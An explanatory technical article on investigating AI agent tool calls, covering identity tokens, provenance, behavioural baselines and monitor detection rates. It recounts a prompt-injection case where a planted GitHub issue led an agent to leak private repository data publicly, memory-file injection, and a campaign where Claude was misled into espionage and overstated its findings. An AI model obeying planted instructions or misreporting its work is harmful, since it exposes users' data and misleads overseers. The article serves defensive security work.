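Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration in which every call looked normal. GitHub hosts code in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers set up an account with a public Pacman game and several private repositories, then posted an issue on the game. In the opening of the issue, which Willison quotes in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, they complained that the game's author gets too little recognition and asked the reader to look through the introductory files of all the author's repositories.

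The user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the game's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, opened the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request, which is a proposed change. Anyone could read it because the game's repository was public. The pull request revealed the user's salary, a plan to move to South America and details of the private repositories.

As bare records, with invented tool names, the run would look roughly like this:

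| Log line | Seen alone | With facts about the data |
|---|---|---|
| list_issues, pacman, OK | The user asked for it | Strangers can write issues, so the text is untrusted |
| read_file, a private repository, OK | The user owns the repository | Private data enters a task about a public game |
| read_file, another private repository, OK | The user owns this one too | More private data enters |
| create_pull_request, pacman, OK | Coding agents do this all day | Anyone can read it, and it contains private data |

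Nobody had tampered with the tools, and the agent used only access that the user had given it. Invariant Labs therefore argues that GitHub can't fix the problem by changing its server. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar theft of passwords through a GitHub issue, after which the logs contain only calls that seem legitimate.

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. Most useful agents have at least one of these, so none of them is suspicious by itself. In the injected export, the balances are the private data, the customer notes contain the malicious instructions, and the upload address is the way to send data out. An agent that summarises notes but can't send anything out can't leak the customer list this way, even if it follows malicious instructions.

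Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Even a careful user would have had to judge each call separately. Invariant Labs proposes a rule that raises a violation if two calls in a session name different repositories. The rule needs only the calls' arguments, so a team could run it over bare records, and it would have caught the agent when it accessed the first private repository.

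The rule also stops a programmer who has good reason to work on two repositories at once. The team needs a trace ID or something similar to know which calls to compare. A narrower rule would flag only a write to a public repository that follows a read from a private one. That requires a label for each repository, and GitHub already marks every repository public or private.

### Whether labelling is practical

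A company can't reasonably label every record by hand, which is the usual objection to labelling, but most labels can come from the data's source. Costa and colleagues put a small wrapper around each tool to label whatever it returns, and used an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests using the boundaries between messages, so that everything from the user gets one label and everything from a given tool gets another.

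Labelling can also start small. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that accepts unlabelled tools and is designed so that any check that passes with partial labels would also pass with complete ones. The sales company could begin with three lists: the tools that return customer data, the fields that outsiders can write in, and the tools that send something out. Making these lists would take perhaps an afternoon for one CRM, and they would have been enough to flag the export call as a combination worth reviewing.

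Label creep is a harder problem. Once an agent has read something confidential, everything it writes afterwards is labelled confidential, and soon the labels no longer separate confidential data from the rest. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this for groups of agents, without using a language model. Labels spread further when messages had to pass through intermediaries. With five working agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, routing messages through a central agent raised the share of calls with a sensitive label by about 5 percentage points compared with direct contact. Keeping sensitive tools with a few agents reduced the creep, but no arrangement prevented it.

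The remedy is to remove labels where that is safe. FIDES can reduce an untrusted email to a yes-or-no answer, such as whether it asks for a meeting, and a company may decide that an attacker can't do much with one answer. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flowed into a call and keeps only their labels. In a replay of a small model under attack, it removed more label creep than most of the alternatives, and a rule against untrusted data still blocked all 34 attack calls. With so few calls, it is hard to rule out a true miss rate of up to about 8%.

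Label creep matters less in an investigation, because the team needs labels for only one run and can assign them after the alert. For the export call, somebody has to find out whether the upload address came from the manager's message, a customer note or an older task. If the host kept the text of all three, searching them for the address may take a minute.

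## Who was calling: the user, the agent and the credential

Suppose the search finds the upload address in the manager's own message. The export then looks requested, provided the manager typed the message. The bare record isn't enough to confirm this, because the only name in it is agent-sales-01, an account. The name shows which credential (a password, key or token that proves an identity) the server accepted, but not who or what was using it.

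### Six identities in one call

| Identity | In the export call | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The sales manager, or somebody using the manager's session | The host's login records; the user named in an access token |
| Organisation | The sales company, which set up the agent | The account's owner; the issuer of the token |
| Agent and its version | The model, instructions and tools as they stood that night | The company's register of agents; its release history |
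| Client application | The software that sent the request | The client identifier in the token; clientInfo in the message |
| Running process | The copy of the agent that was running at 02:14 | The process's own credential; the machine's logs |
| Account | agent-sales-01 | The bare record |

One application can run several agents, and one agent can run as several processes at once. The agent's version also matters, because a company can change an agent without renaming it. If somebody rewrote the agent's instructions on Tuesday and it overreached on Wednesday, the new instructions may be the cause, in which case every other copy of that version will have the same problem.

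The organisation is on the list because its wishes can differ from the user's. Surapani and colleagues point out that a user may ask for something company policy prohibits, and that a company may install tools a particular user has no right to use.

The clientInfo field contains the client application's unverified claim about itself. The client_id field in an access token is more reliable because the authorization server sets it, ideally after checking the client's credentials. Kasselman and colleagues use client_id to identify the agent, which works if each agent has its own. If a host runs five agents under one client_id, an auditor can't tell from the token which of them made the call.

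Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software that needs an identity of its own. Each agent gets exactly one identifier, which might look like this:

```
spiffe://company.example/sales/agent-01
```

Anyone can copy that line, so the agent also needs a credential that ties the identifier to a secret key. The agent uses the key to prove its identity without sending the key. Such credentials should expire quickly and renew automatically. Many programs use a static API key instead, a fixed string that works for whoever holds it. Kasselman and colleagues call this an antipattern for agents, because such a key conveys no identity, usually lasts a long time and is awkward to replace.

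### A shared account and the confused deputy

A service account is an account for a program rather than a person. Suppose twelve salespeople, a nightly job and a test copy of the agent all use the service account agent-sales-01. The CRM's log shows the same name for all of them. The account also needs enough access for the most senior of the twelve, so the CRM can't apply anyone's individual limits.

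This leads to the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority for somebody who lacks it. For example, a trainee who may only look up Irish customers might ask the agent to export the whole EU list. The CRM checks whether agent-sales-01 may export the list, finds that it may, and returns the list. The check worked as designed, but it tested the agent's rights instead of the trainee's.

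The CRM could refuse the call if it also carried the trainee's identity. This would not stop the injected export. Whoever planted the note has no right to the list, but the call carries the identity of the manager, who does. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy problem, in which untrusted text triggers actions under the user's authority. They want the check on each call to consider who passed authority to whom and where the text that prompted the call came from. Checking only the authority would allow the injected export.

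### Delegation and impersonation

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program get limited access to a service without the user's password. The program receives an access token and presents it with each request. Many tokens are JSON Web Tokens, short pieces of structured text whose fields are called claims. The issuer normally signs the token, so the agent can't change a claim without invalidating the signature.

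*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes two ways for a program to use a person's rights. Under impersonation, the program is indistinguishable from the person to any service that receives the token. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both the program and the person.

Here is an invented delegation token for the export call, without its times of issue and expiry:

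```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://crm-tools.company.example",
  "sub": "manager@company.example",
  "client_id": "agent-sales-01",
  "scope": "crm.read crm.export",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-sales-01"
  }
}
```

The iss claim identifies the issuer, and aud identifies the service that should accept the token. The sub claim identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, here the manager, and act identifies the agent, here agent-sales-01. The scope claim lists what the token permits.

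An impersonation token would have the same `sub` claim but no `act` claim. A CRM that logged only the subject would record an export by the manager. This can be worse for an investigator than the shared account, which makes it obvious that the person is unknown. In the injected case, the log would attribute the call to the manager, who never asked for it.

Delegation can also pass through several programs. In the format from Jones and colleagues, the outermost `act` claim identifies the current actor, and earlier actors are nested inside it, with the first one deepest. Services must base access decisions only on the current actor and the token's top-level claims. The earlier actors are recorded for information, so they are more useful to an investigator than to the CRM.

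### When one agent calls another

An access token usually works for many requests, so a thief who finds one in a log file can use it for something else. A transaction token is a short-lived replacement that covers a single transaction and that services pass along inside one organisation. According to Kasselman and colleagues, it can be tied to details such as the amount of a payment, so nobody can use it for a different amount. If the company tied the export's token to the upload address, a service further along couldn't substitute another address, but this wouldn't correct an address that was already wrong when the company issued the token.

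Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, proposes a claim called agentic_ctx that records which agents took part. Suppose the manager had typed the request to a general office assistant, assistant-07, which passed the job to agent-sales-01. The assistant presents its access token to the company's gateway. The gateway exchanges it for a transaction token at a central token service and forwards the new token to agent-sales-01. Before agent-sales-01 calls the next service, it asks the token service for a replacement, and some of the claims change:

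| Claim | First token | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| txn, the transaction's identifier | export-0214 | Unchanged |
| sub | The manager | Unchanged |
| aud | The company's own services | Unchanged |
| act | assistant-07 | Unchanged |
| scope | crm.read crm.export | The same or narrower |
| req_wl, the programs that requested tokens | The gateway | The gateway, agent-sales-01 |
| agentic_ctx: originator.id | assistant-07 | Unchanged |
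| agentic_ctx: proximate_agent.id | assistant-07 | agent-sales-01 |
| agentic_ctx: hop_count | 1 | 2 |
| agentic_ctx: min_assurance_level (optional) | low | Still low, even if the company rates agent-sales-01 "high" |

The last row is meant to prevent what Raut calls identity laundering, in which an unvetted agent gets a request past the controls by sending it through a trusted one. The CRM could refuse bulk exports whenever the level is "low", no matter which agent makes the final call.

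Under Jones and colleagues' older rule, the outermost act claim identifies the current actor, but in Raut's draft it still identifies the first agent, and proximate_agent.id identifies the current one. An investigator who applied the older rule to the replacement token would blame assistant-07 for a call that agent-sales-01 made. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, says that existing specifications define no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. A company that collects tokens from several systems should therefore store each token's type along with its claims.

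With three agents in a row, agentic_ctx identifies only the first and the last. The middle one should still appear in req_wl, but that list doesn't mark which programs were agents. The token service's log is fuller and should record the transaction identifier, the time, the agent and the hop count for every exchange. It doesn't have to include the tool or its arguments, so the investigator still has to match it with the CRM's log using the transaction identifier.

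All of this depends on agents asking for replacement tokens. The draft only recommends this, unless the company bases access rules on the hop count or assurance level. If agent-sales-01 passed on the first token instead, the CRM would receive the ID assistant-07 and a hop count of 1. The true number of agents may therefore be higher than the hop count in a company that doesn't enforce replacement.

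### An agent acting on its own

A scheduled job runs without a user present. The agent logs in with its own credentials, and the token's `sub` is typically the agent. The draft forbids an `act` claim in this case because it would mean that somebody had delegated authority to the agent, and nobody has. The agent's name still appears in `originator.id`, which is one reason that field exists.

A token for a user's request may omit the `act` claim, so a missing claim doesn't prove that the agent was working alone. The `sub` claim is a better guide. If `sub` is the manager, the agent was using the manager's authority. If it is `agent-sales-01`, the agent was using its own authority, and the token won't identify the person who set up the job.

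### What changed in the latest draft

The details above come from version 03, dated October 2026. In the Raut draft from May, the current agent was in a plain field called current_actor, so a company that adopted that draft may have both names in its logs. The new version also adds optional session identifiers, which help an agent's owners find the right run in their own logs. The agent's software supplies these identifiers and nobody verifies them, so services must not use them to decide on access.

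A third change makes an investigator's work harder. The May version allowed a company to put extra facts in the token, such as the agent's software version and model name. Version 03 recommends looking these up in a separate store, because a token's values can go out of date while the store stays current. Current values suit a CRM deciding whether to allow a call, but an investigator the next morning needs the values from 02:14, and the current ones are misleading if somebody updated the agent at six. The draft says the store should log its changes. A company that follows this advice can work out the earlier version, and it could also write the version into the audit record at the time of the call.

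Neither the Raut draft nor the proposal from Kasselman and colleagues is a finished standard. As of its May version, the Raut draft was one person's proposal, without a working group's backing. An IETF working group has adopted the Kasselman proposal and replaced it with its own draft.

### Connecting through the company's login

In the ordinary MCP arrangement, each server can send the user to its own authorization server for approval. An employee who connects an agent to eight servers may click through eight approval screens, and the employer may have no record of any of them. MCP's enterprise-managed authorization, an optional extension, moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service that handles its employees' logins. For the CRM, it works like this:

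1. The manager signs in to the host with the company login, and the host receives a token that identifies the manager.
2. The host asks the identity provider to exchange this for a grant addressed to the CRM's authorization server. The identity provider first checks whether company policy lets this employee use this application with the CRM.
3. The host presents the grant to the CRM's authorization server and receives an access token.
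4. The host sends the access token with its calls.

The method uses a draft OAuth grant. Kasselman and colleagues also recommend this grant for companies whose authorization servers all trust the same identity provider, because users then don't have to log in again for each service. Investigators can see in one place which employee connected which application to which server, and administrators can cut off a connection there. But the identity provider takes part when the host obtains access, not each time it calls a tool. Its log could show that the manager's host got access to the CRM at 17:30 and contain nothing about the export at 02:14. The method also starts from an employee's login, so a job that runs under the agent's own authority has to get access another way.

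In February 2026, the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the standards agency NIST, published a concept paper on the identity and authorization of software and AI agents. It proposes a project to show how companies can apply existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, to agents. The center asks for comments on whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and verifiable, and how to tie an agent's actions back to the person who authorised them. The paper doesn't recommend a log format.

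### Where identity stops helping

Suppose the company had done all of this, so that the manager used the company login, the agent had its own short-lived credential, and the token for the export identified both. The injected and overreaching exports would still have the same token as the requested one, because the manager's agent made all three calls with the manager's authority. Authentication shows which agent sent a request but not whether the agent should have sent it, which is why Surapani and colleagues call it "necessary but insufficient."

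Raut requires companies to keep the exchange of tokens out of the model's reach, so that a planted note can't make the model fetch a different token or leak the one it has. This is a good rule, but it doesn't prevent the injected export, because the software around the model obtains a valid token for every call to a protected service, including calls caused by a planted note.

A tighter scope could have prevented some of the damage. If the token had permitted only crm.read, the CRM would have refused both the overreaching export and the injected one, and the refusal would have been a useful log entry. But someone has to work out the scope from the task beforehand, as with the intent graph.

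The token for the impostor's export contains the same names. Even a passkey, a login method that resists fake websites, doesn't help once an intruder has the session, because every token issued from it still carries the manager's name. The name also doesn't show that the manager was present at the time of the call. An authorization server can give a program a refresh token, which Jones and colleagues mention as a way to keep access when the user is no longer present. An agent can therefore make a call under the manager's name at 02:14 using a login from the previous afternoon.

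| Explanation | Subject and actor in the token | Identity evidence that could set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | Manager, agent-sales-01 | The manager approved this export through a separate, fresh login |
| Injected | Manager, agent-sales-01 | None, because the note's author never logs in to anything |
| Overreach | Manager, agent-sales-01 | None, because the right agent was acting for the right person |
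| Impostor | Manager, agent-sales-01 | Somebody used the session from an unfamiliar device or network, or failed a fresh login |

Identity can separate the impostor from the other three only if the company kept more than the names. It also needs the session's device and network address, recorded both at login and when somebody typed the request. An unfamiliar address is still weak evidence, since managers travel, and an intruder who controls the manager's own laptop won't produce one. In that case, unusual behaviour after the login may be the only clue.

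A fresh check at the time of the export is stronger. Kasselman and colleagues describe a protocol that sends an approval request to the user's phone, which an intruder with only the stolen session couldn't answer. The manager could also refuse an injected or overreaching export, provided the request included the customer list and the address. If the manager had requested the export but was asleep, the mailing would wait until morning. That would be inconvenient but probably acceptable, since the export contains 2,400 customers' balances. Kasselman and colleagues warn that the protocol wasn't designed for approvals in the middle of a task, so it may need further work.

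A fifth explanation is that the agent had nothing to do with the export, and this is where good credentials help most. Someone who copied a static key and used it from another computer would leave the same bare record. If the server requires the caller to prove that it holds the agent's secret key, a copied token is useless without that key. The team can then be fairly sure that the export came from the agent's own process, unless an intruder had broken into the machine it runs on.

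## What the agent did before: the same run and earlier weeks

If an intruder works from the manager's own laptop, every token contains the right names, but the intruder may still behave unlike the manager. For example, the manager may never have exported a customer list before, or the agent may have spent the ten minutes before 02:14 searching for things the manager never asks about.

These clues come from two kinds of history. The run history is the series of calls that led to this one within the same task, and it mostly helps to explain a call that already looks suspicious. A baseline describes how an agent or a user usually behaves, based on weeks of records. A security team compares new behaviour with the baseline, which can help it find suspicious calls.

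### The calls before the export

If the records share a trace ID, the team can list everything the agent did before the export. These invented calls would fit the four explanations:

| Explanation | Earlier calls in the run | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | One lookup in the list of suppliers, which returned the upload address | The agent was finding out where to send the list |
| Injected | 60 reads of customer notes, one of which contained the upload address | The address came from text that outsiders can write |
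| Overreach | A customer search that stopped after 100 results | The agent couldn't get a full count and took the whole list instead |
| Impostor | Searches for the largest balances, then for tools that send files | Somebody was finding out what there was to take |

The export line is identical in all four runs, but its meaning depends on the reads before it. The export looks like the next step of a mailing if the agent first looked up a supplier, but like a change of direction if it first read 60 customer notes.

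The order of calls doesn't prove that one caused another. A manager could ask for a summary of the notes and then for an export, and that run would look much like the injected one. The cause can also lie outside the run. Surapani and colleagues point out that planning steps, retrieved documents and other agents can come between a request and the action. An agent may also keep notes in a memory file that it reads at the start of each run. According to *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026), researchers at Cisco showed in March 2026 that instructions planted in Claude Code's memory file could alter its behaviour in later sessions. If an agent copied an instruction from a customer note into its memory file on Monday and exported the list on Tuesday, Tuesday's run would not show it reading the note. The team therefore also needs to know which files the agent loaded when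 it started.

### Detecting odd runs automatically

*TraceAegis* (2025) describes a system that learns the usual structure of an agent's tool calls and looks for two kinds of anomaly. The first is a break in the expected order. If the sales agent normally checks a supplier's contract before it exports anything, an export without that check would be an anomaly. The second is a run where the calls are in the expected order but their contents are inconsistent, as when the agent checks one supplier's contract and sends the list to another.

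In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) measured how much such a detector depends on what the log contains. The main test used 605 normal runs and 3,797 attacked ones, in which the attacker had altered the calls' arguments, the tools' answers or both. One version of the detector received only metadata: the tool names, the length of each answer and a number computed from the arguments. Another received the text of the arguments and answers.

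The scores below are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked run higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| The detector sees | Tasks that also appeared in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text of arguments and answers | 0.992 | 0.891 |

The metadata detector did well on familiar tasks because it had learned which tools go with which task. On new tasks, it was not much better than guessing. Many published detection rates come from tests that include familiar tasks, so a company whose agents get new work every week should give those rates less weight.

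With the text available, a simpler kind of model did better still, scoring 0.975 on new tasks. It caught 93% of attacked runs and flagged 7% of normal ones. However, all the attacked runs came from one model while the normal runs came from eight, so the detector may partly have recognised that model's writing style. On a second dataset, with shorter runs and subtler attacks, no detector scored above 0.784.

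Attacks that changed only an argument were the hardest to detect. One of the detectors caught 37% of these, compared with 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and answers. A false address for the mailing firm is a change to one argument, so a security team shouldn't count on this kind of detector to notice it. The detector also works only on finished runs, after the agent has sent the list.

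### Building a baseline

Zavrak's main detectors learn from labelled examples of attacks, which most companies don't have. A baseline needs only records of normal work. Shavit builds one from the most recent 20 calls, using three groups of measurements:

- Tool frequencies, meaning the share of calls that go to each tool.
- The variety of arguments for each tool, measured as entropy. An agent that always asks for the same country has an entropy of zero, and one that switches evenly between two countries has an entropy of one bit.
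- The timing of calls, including the average gap between them and how much the gaps vary.

The next step is to turn these measurements into one number that shows how unusual the current behaviour is. Adding up the differences from the average would be misleading, because some measurements vary a lot anyway and some rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both:

D(φ) = √[(φ − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (φ − μ)]

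Here φ is the list of current measurements and μ is the list of their usual averages. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each measurement varies and how strongly each pair varies together. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation from failing when a measurement has never varied.

Suppose agent-sales-01 makes 40 customer searches and opens 20 customer records on an average day. The standard deviations, which measure the usual spread, are 10 searches and 5 records. Days with many searches usually also have many opened records, with a correlation of 0.8. Leaving out λ, the calculation is

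Σ = [100 40; 40 25], so D² = (25a² − 80ab + 100b²) / 900

where a is the difference from the average number of searches and b is the difference from the average number of records.

| Day | Searches | Records opened | a, b | D² | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 50 | 25 | 10, 5 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| Odd | 50 | 15 | 10, −5 | 10 | 3.16 |

On both days, each count is exactly one standard deviation from its average, but the second day is three times as far from normal because searches went up while opened records went down. Somebody may have been looking for a particular customer, or the search tool may have started to return fuller answers, and the distance is the same in either case.

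The formula also shows why one bad call can go unnoticed. Suppose the agent has never used crm_export, then calls it once in a window of 20 calls. The tool's share of calls rises from zero to 0.05. With λ at 0.01, the value Shavit used for one of the baselines, that change alone gives a distance of √(0.05² / 0.01) = 0.5, which is less than the distance on the busy day. A plain rule that reports the first use of any export tool would do better here.

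### Twelve synthetic users and three attacks

Shavit tested baselines alongside the check against the user's request. The AgentDojo runs were three to five calls long, so Shavit joined 20 to 30 tasks into sessions of about 51 calls. Each of the twelve synthetic users had their own mix of email, calendar, file and other tasks, and their own pace.

There were three attacks. In a takeover, all tasks after some point in the session came from the user whose habits differed most from the original user's. In gradual drift, such tasks slowly became more common. In a hijack, the user stayed the same, but one or two tasks contained a prompt injection.

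Shavit set each detector to wrongly flag 5% of legitimate calls. The table shows the share of malicious calls each detector caught at that setting. Random guessing would catch 5%.

| Detector | Takeover | Drift | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check against the request | 5.3% | 5.0% | 76.2% |
| Baseline from the same session | 11.9% | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Baseline from the user's earlier sessions | 24.2% | 12.8% | 7.2% |
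| Earlier sessions, plus the request check's score | 19.5% | 9.1% | 12.1% |

The check against the request caught 76% of hijacked calls, while the behavioural detectors caught 7% to 12%. On takeovers, which the request check can't detect, the best behavioural detector caught 24%.

Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. The request check compares a call with the current task, so it finds no mismatch after a takeover, when the intruder sets the tasks. A baseline compares present activity with past activity. One or two injected calls among fifty ordinary ones hardly change the overall mix, so a hijacked session still looks like the same person's work.

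Feeding the request check's score into the baseline made it worse at detecting takeovers and drift, as the last row shows. It made the baseline better at detecting hijacks, but the request check alone was far better at that. The score contains no information about who is typing, so for takeovers it only adds noise. A team should keep the two results separate and look at both.

A takeover consists of many calls and the detector can flag any of them, so a team that counted alarms over a whole session would probably notice more takeovers than the 24% suggests. The team would also have to allow for false alarms, since 5% of 51 legitimate calls is two or three per session.

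The experiment was small and artificial. Shavit invented the users' habits and pace, and their mixtures of tasks overlapped. Real people may be easier to tell apart, or harder if a whole sales department does the same job. Shavit couldn't check this on the available production logs, because they covered a single endpoint and the clients shared addresses. Session length also mattered. In sessions of about 20 calls, the baseline built within the session performed close to chance.

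*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a different problem, finding unapproved agents on company computers. A program that both starts other programs and connects to a model service is probably an agent. Neither sign is enough alone, because ordinary developer tools also start other programs and simple chat programs also connect to model services.

### Why an agent's baseline goes out of date

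Baselines depend on normal behaviour staying roughly the same. People change their habits slowly, but an agent's behaviour can change overnight when its maker releases a new model.

In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 20 models on the same tasks with the same surrounding software. GPT-5.4 looked up its records of earlier work 0.14 times per task, while GPT-5.5 did so 6.41 times. Both made about 13 or 14 calls per task to the systems they were working on. If a company had switched from one model to the other, a baseline of tool frequencies would have immediately raised a false alarm.

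In Oderinwale (2026), *Agent trajectories as programs*, the average number of steps in a coding run rose from 17 with Claude 3 Opus to 65 with Claude 4. These models are old, but they show how large the changes between models can be. A program could also identify which agent had produced a run from its habits 85.7% of the time. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to recognise an agent by its behaviour, but it also means that a replacement model's behaviour will look unfamiliar.

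The software around the model affects an agent's habits about as much as the model's generation does. Oderinwale compared how often agents took each kind of action, on a scale from 0 (identical habits) to 1 (no overlap). Different generations of the same model family were 0.518 apart, and the same model in two different programs was 0.533 apart. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) also lists the agent's written instructions, its tools and the feedback it gets while working as influences, so a company can change an agent's baseline by rewriting its instructions.

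Varied work has the same effect. If the sales department uses agent-sales-01 for customer questions in March and for the spring mailing in April, the rise in exports is real but harmless. Changes in other systems can also affect how many calls an agent makes. Huang and colleagues altered parts of the agents' surroundings without announcing it, such as by moving resources or changing rules. The average number of rounds of tool use per task rose from 10.7 to 12.7 on the first affected task and had mostly fallen back by the fourth. An agent that suddenly makes more calls may therefore be looking for a folder that somebody moved.

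A company can prepare for a planned model change by measuring how it affects the agent. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, kept an agent's role, memory and rules fixed and replaced only the model. They ran each model twice to see how much its behaviour varied without a change, then compared how often the agent followed company rules under pressure with each model. In two of three pairs, the difference was larger than chance would explain, though small, at 2.5 and 3.3 percentage points. The study did not measure which tools the agent called, but the method would work for that too. The sales company could run the old and new models on the same fifty tasks, measure the change and start a new baseline on the day of the switch. Asking the agent whether it still follows the rules would not replace this test, because every model in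 the study said in every run that it would follow them, and then sometimes broke them.

A baseline that updates itself avoids much of this work, but it can absorb a patient intruder's gradual changes as normal behavior. In Shavit's test, though, the baseline that kept learning within the session caught slightly more drift than the fixed one. But those sessions were short, and an intruder with several weeks could move much more slowly.

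A change in behaviour is therefore a reason to look for a cause. *MCPShield* (2026) describes a system that monitors MCP servers for changes in behaviour. It compares a recent period with an earlier one and asks a language model to rate the change from 1 to 5. The model is instructed not to treat change alone as malicious, and to reserve high scores for behaviour that contradicts a tool's description or has risky side effects. For the sales agent, a reviewer would first check the release history. If nobody has changed the model, the prompt or the tools, the remaining explanations are more worrying.

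### What 02:14 shows

The time of the export call is one of the weakest details to judge it by, although most people notice it first. In *MCP security risks*, Mooney suggests watching for sensitive tools called by new users or "outside typical hours". The second check makes sense for people, since they sleep, but an agent may run at night because a scheduler started it, a long task from the afternoon is still going, or its user is in another time zone.

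The hour of a call is more informative when the team compares it with the right history. An export at 02:14 on a Tuesday is reassuring if agent-sales-01 has exported a list at about two every Tuesday for a year, and slightly suspicious if the account has never been active at night. The best comparison is between when somebody typed the request and the manager's usual working hours. A request typed at five in the afternoon fits a manager who then went home, but one typed at 02:12 by someone who has never worked at night would justify a phone call.

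The gaps between calls have a similar weakness because they depend on the speed of the model and how busy the servers are. Mooney recommends combining signals, such as a burst of calls followed by arguments unlike any the tool has received before. A surge of calls from a user who has just had several failed logins, or who seems to have travelled impossibly fast, points to a stolen account. For the export call, an unfamiliar device together with a first export would be far more informative than either alone, and both would be more informative than the hour of the call.

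### GTG-1002: a false purpose and ordinary requests

The stated purpose can itself be false, as it was in an operation described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code and MCP tools against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

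The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software also divided the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone. Both tactics would have been a problem for the checks in earlier sections. Security testers do make such calls, so a program that compared each call with the stated purpose would probably have found a match. A reviewer who saw one task at a time would have had little reason to object.

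According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any person could type. Far more data also went into the model than text came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the AI was analysing stolen data rather than writing explanations for someone to read. These facts describe the activity as a whole, so no single record could have contained them.

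This evidence is limited because the report gives no threshold or false positive rate, and a genuine security test can also be fast and last for days. The pattern became visible only after the campaign was under way, and by then the group had already got into some of its targets. High speed is also normal in some settings, such as when a sales agent reads 60 notes in a minute as part of its job.

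As the model's provider, Anthropic could also see the prompts and follow the activity across sessions, which few companies can do. Each target could see only the traffic that reached its own systems. Claude's own reports would have been unreliable, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

The sales company could face a smaller version of the same problem. An intruder using the manager's session might tell the agent that the company is checking its customer data for errors, then ask for a different country's customers on each of several evenings. Each export would match its request, so a reviewer would need a total kept across weeks of sessions to see that the intruder had taken the whole European customer list.

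## The enriched record and how a security team judges a call with it

To catch an intruder who exports one country's customer data each evening, a security team has to add up the exports, but a bare record doesn't include the number of customers in each one. The table below combines the facts from the earlier sections into one enriched record.

| Field | Question it answers | Who can supply it | How far to trust it | Cost |
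|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and trace ID | When was the call, and which other calls belong to the same task? | Every recorder | Good for finding records, though a client can copy another task's ID | Almost nothing |
| Tool and arguments | What did the agent ask for? | Gateway or MCP server | High | Low, but arguments can contain personal data |
| Result | What happened? | MCP server and the service behind it | High for the data read, low for what the tool did with it afterwards | Data access logs are large and may cost extra |
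| User's request, up to the time of the call | Did anybody ask for this? | Host | High for the words, low for who typed them | The most private text in the record |
| Standing purpose | What is the agent for? | The agent's settings or the scheduled job | High, but often too general | Low |
| Stated reason | How does the agent explain the call? | Agent | Low; a lead to check | Low |
| Data | What was in the file, and how much? | The CRM and a list of sensitive fields | As good as the list | Perhaps an afternoon for one CRM, then upkeep |
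| Destination | Who received the data? | List of suppliers | High for known suppliers | Upkeep |
| Provenance of arguments | Where did the address come from? | Host | High if the host kept the text | Storing what the agent read |
| Identity | Which person, agent version and credential? | Access token, release history | High for the names | A separate credential for each agent |
| Device and network | Was it the user's own session? | Login service, host | Moderate | Shows where employees are |
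| Checks and approvals | Which rule allowed the call, and who agreed to it? | Gateway, authorization server | High if the approval prompt showed the details | Interrupts people |
| Earlier calls in the run | What led up to the call? | Every record with the same trace ID | High for the order, low for the cause | One search |
| Baseline | Is the call unusual? | Weeks of older records | Low on its own | False alarms, and a profile of each employee |

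A company that can't collect all of this should start with the user's request, the source of the address, and the device. For the export call, these three would largely distinguish the four explanations. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

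### Four published formats

Several works discussed earlier propose a format for such records. Bindschaedler and colleagues put eight fields in each event. Chen and colleagues give an example log entry for an agent that reads a file, but warn against deploying it as is. Surapani and colleagues list seven things to log. Kühlewind and Birkholz use separate types of record for conversations, actions, delegations and permission changes.

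| Content | Bindschaedler and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Surapani and colleagues | Kühlewind and Birkholz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | No field | Hash only | Task, prompt or instruction | Full conversation, or a hash of it |
| Tool and arguments | Both as proposed and as run | Plain and hashed | Yes, with sensitive parts removed | Service and operation |
| Result | Answer or error, and what changed | Status, size and hash | Yes | In the service's own records |
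| Authority | Requesting agent and the scope it passed on | Permission token and time left on it | Chain of delegation, scope and expiry | The same, plus every change |
| Rule that allowed the call | Yes, with its version | Yes, with its version | Yes, with a risk score | No field |
| Human approval | Approver, prompt and time | No field | Approval status | Yes |
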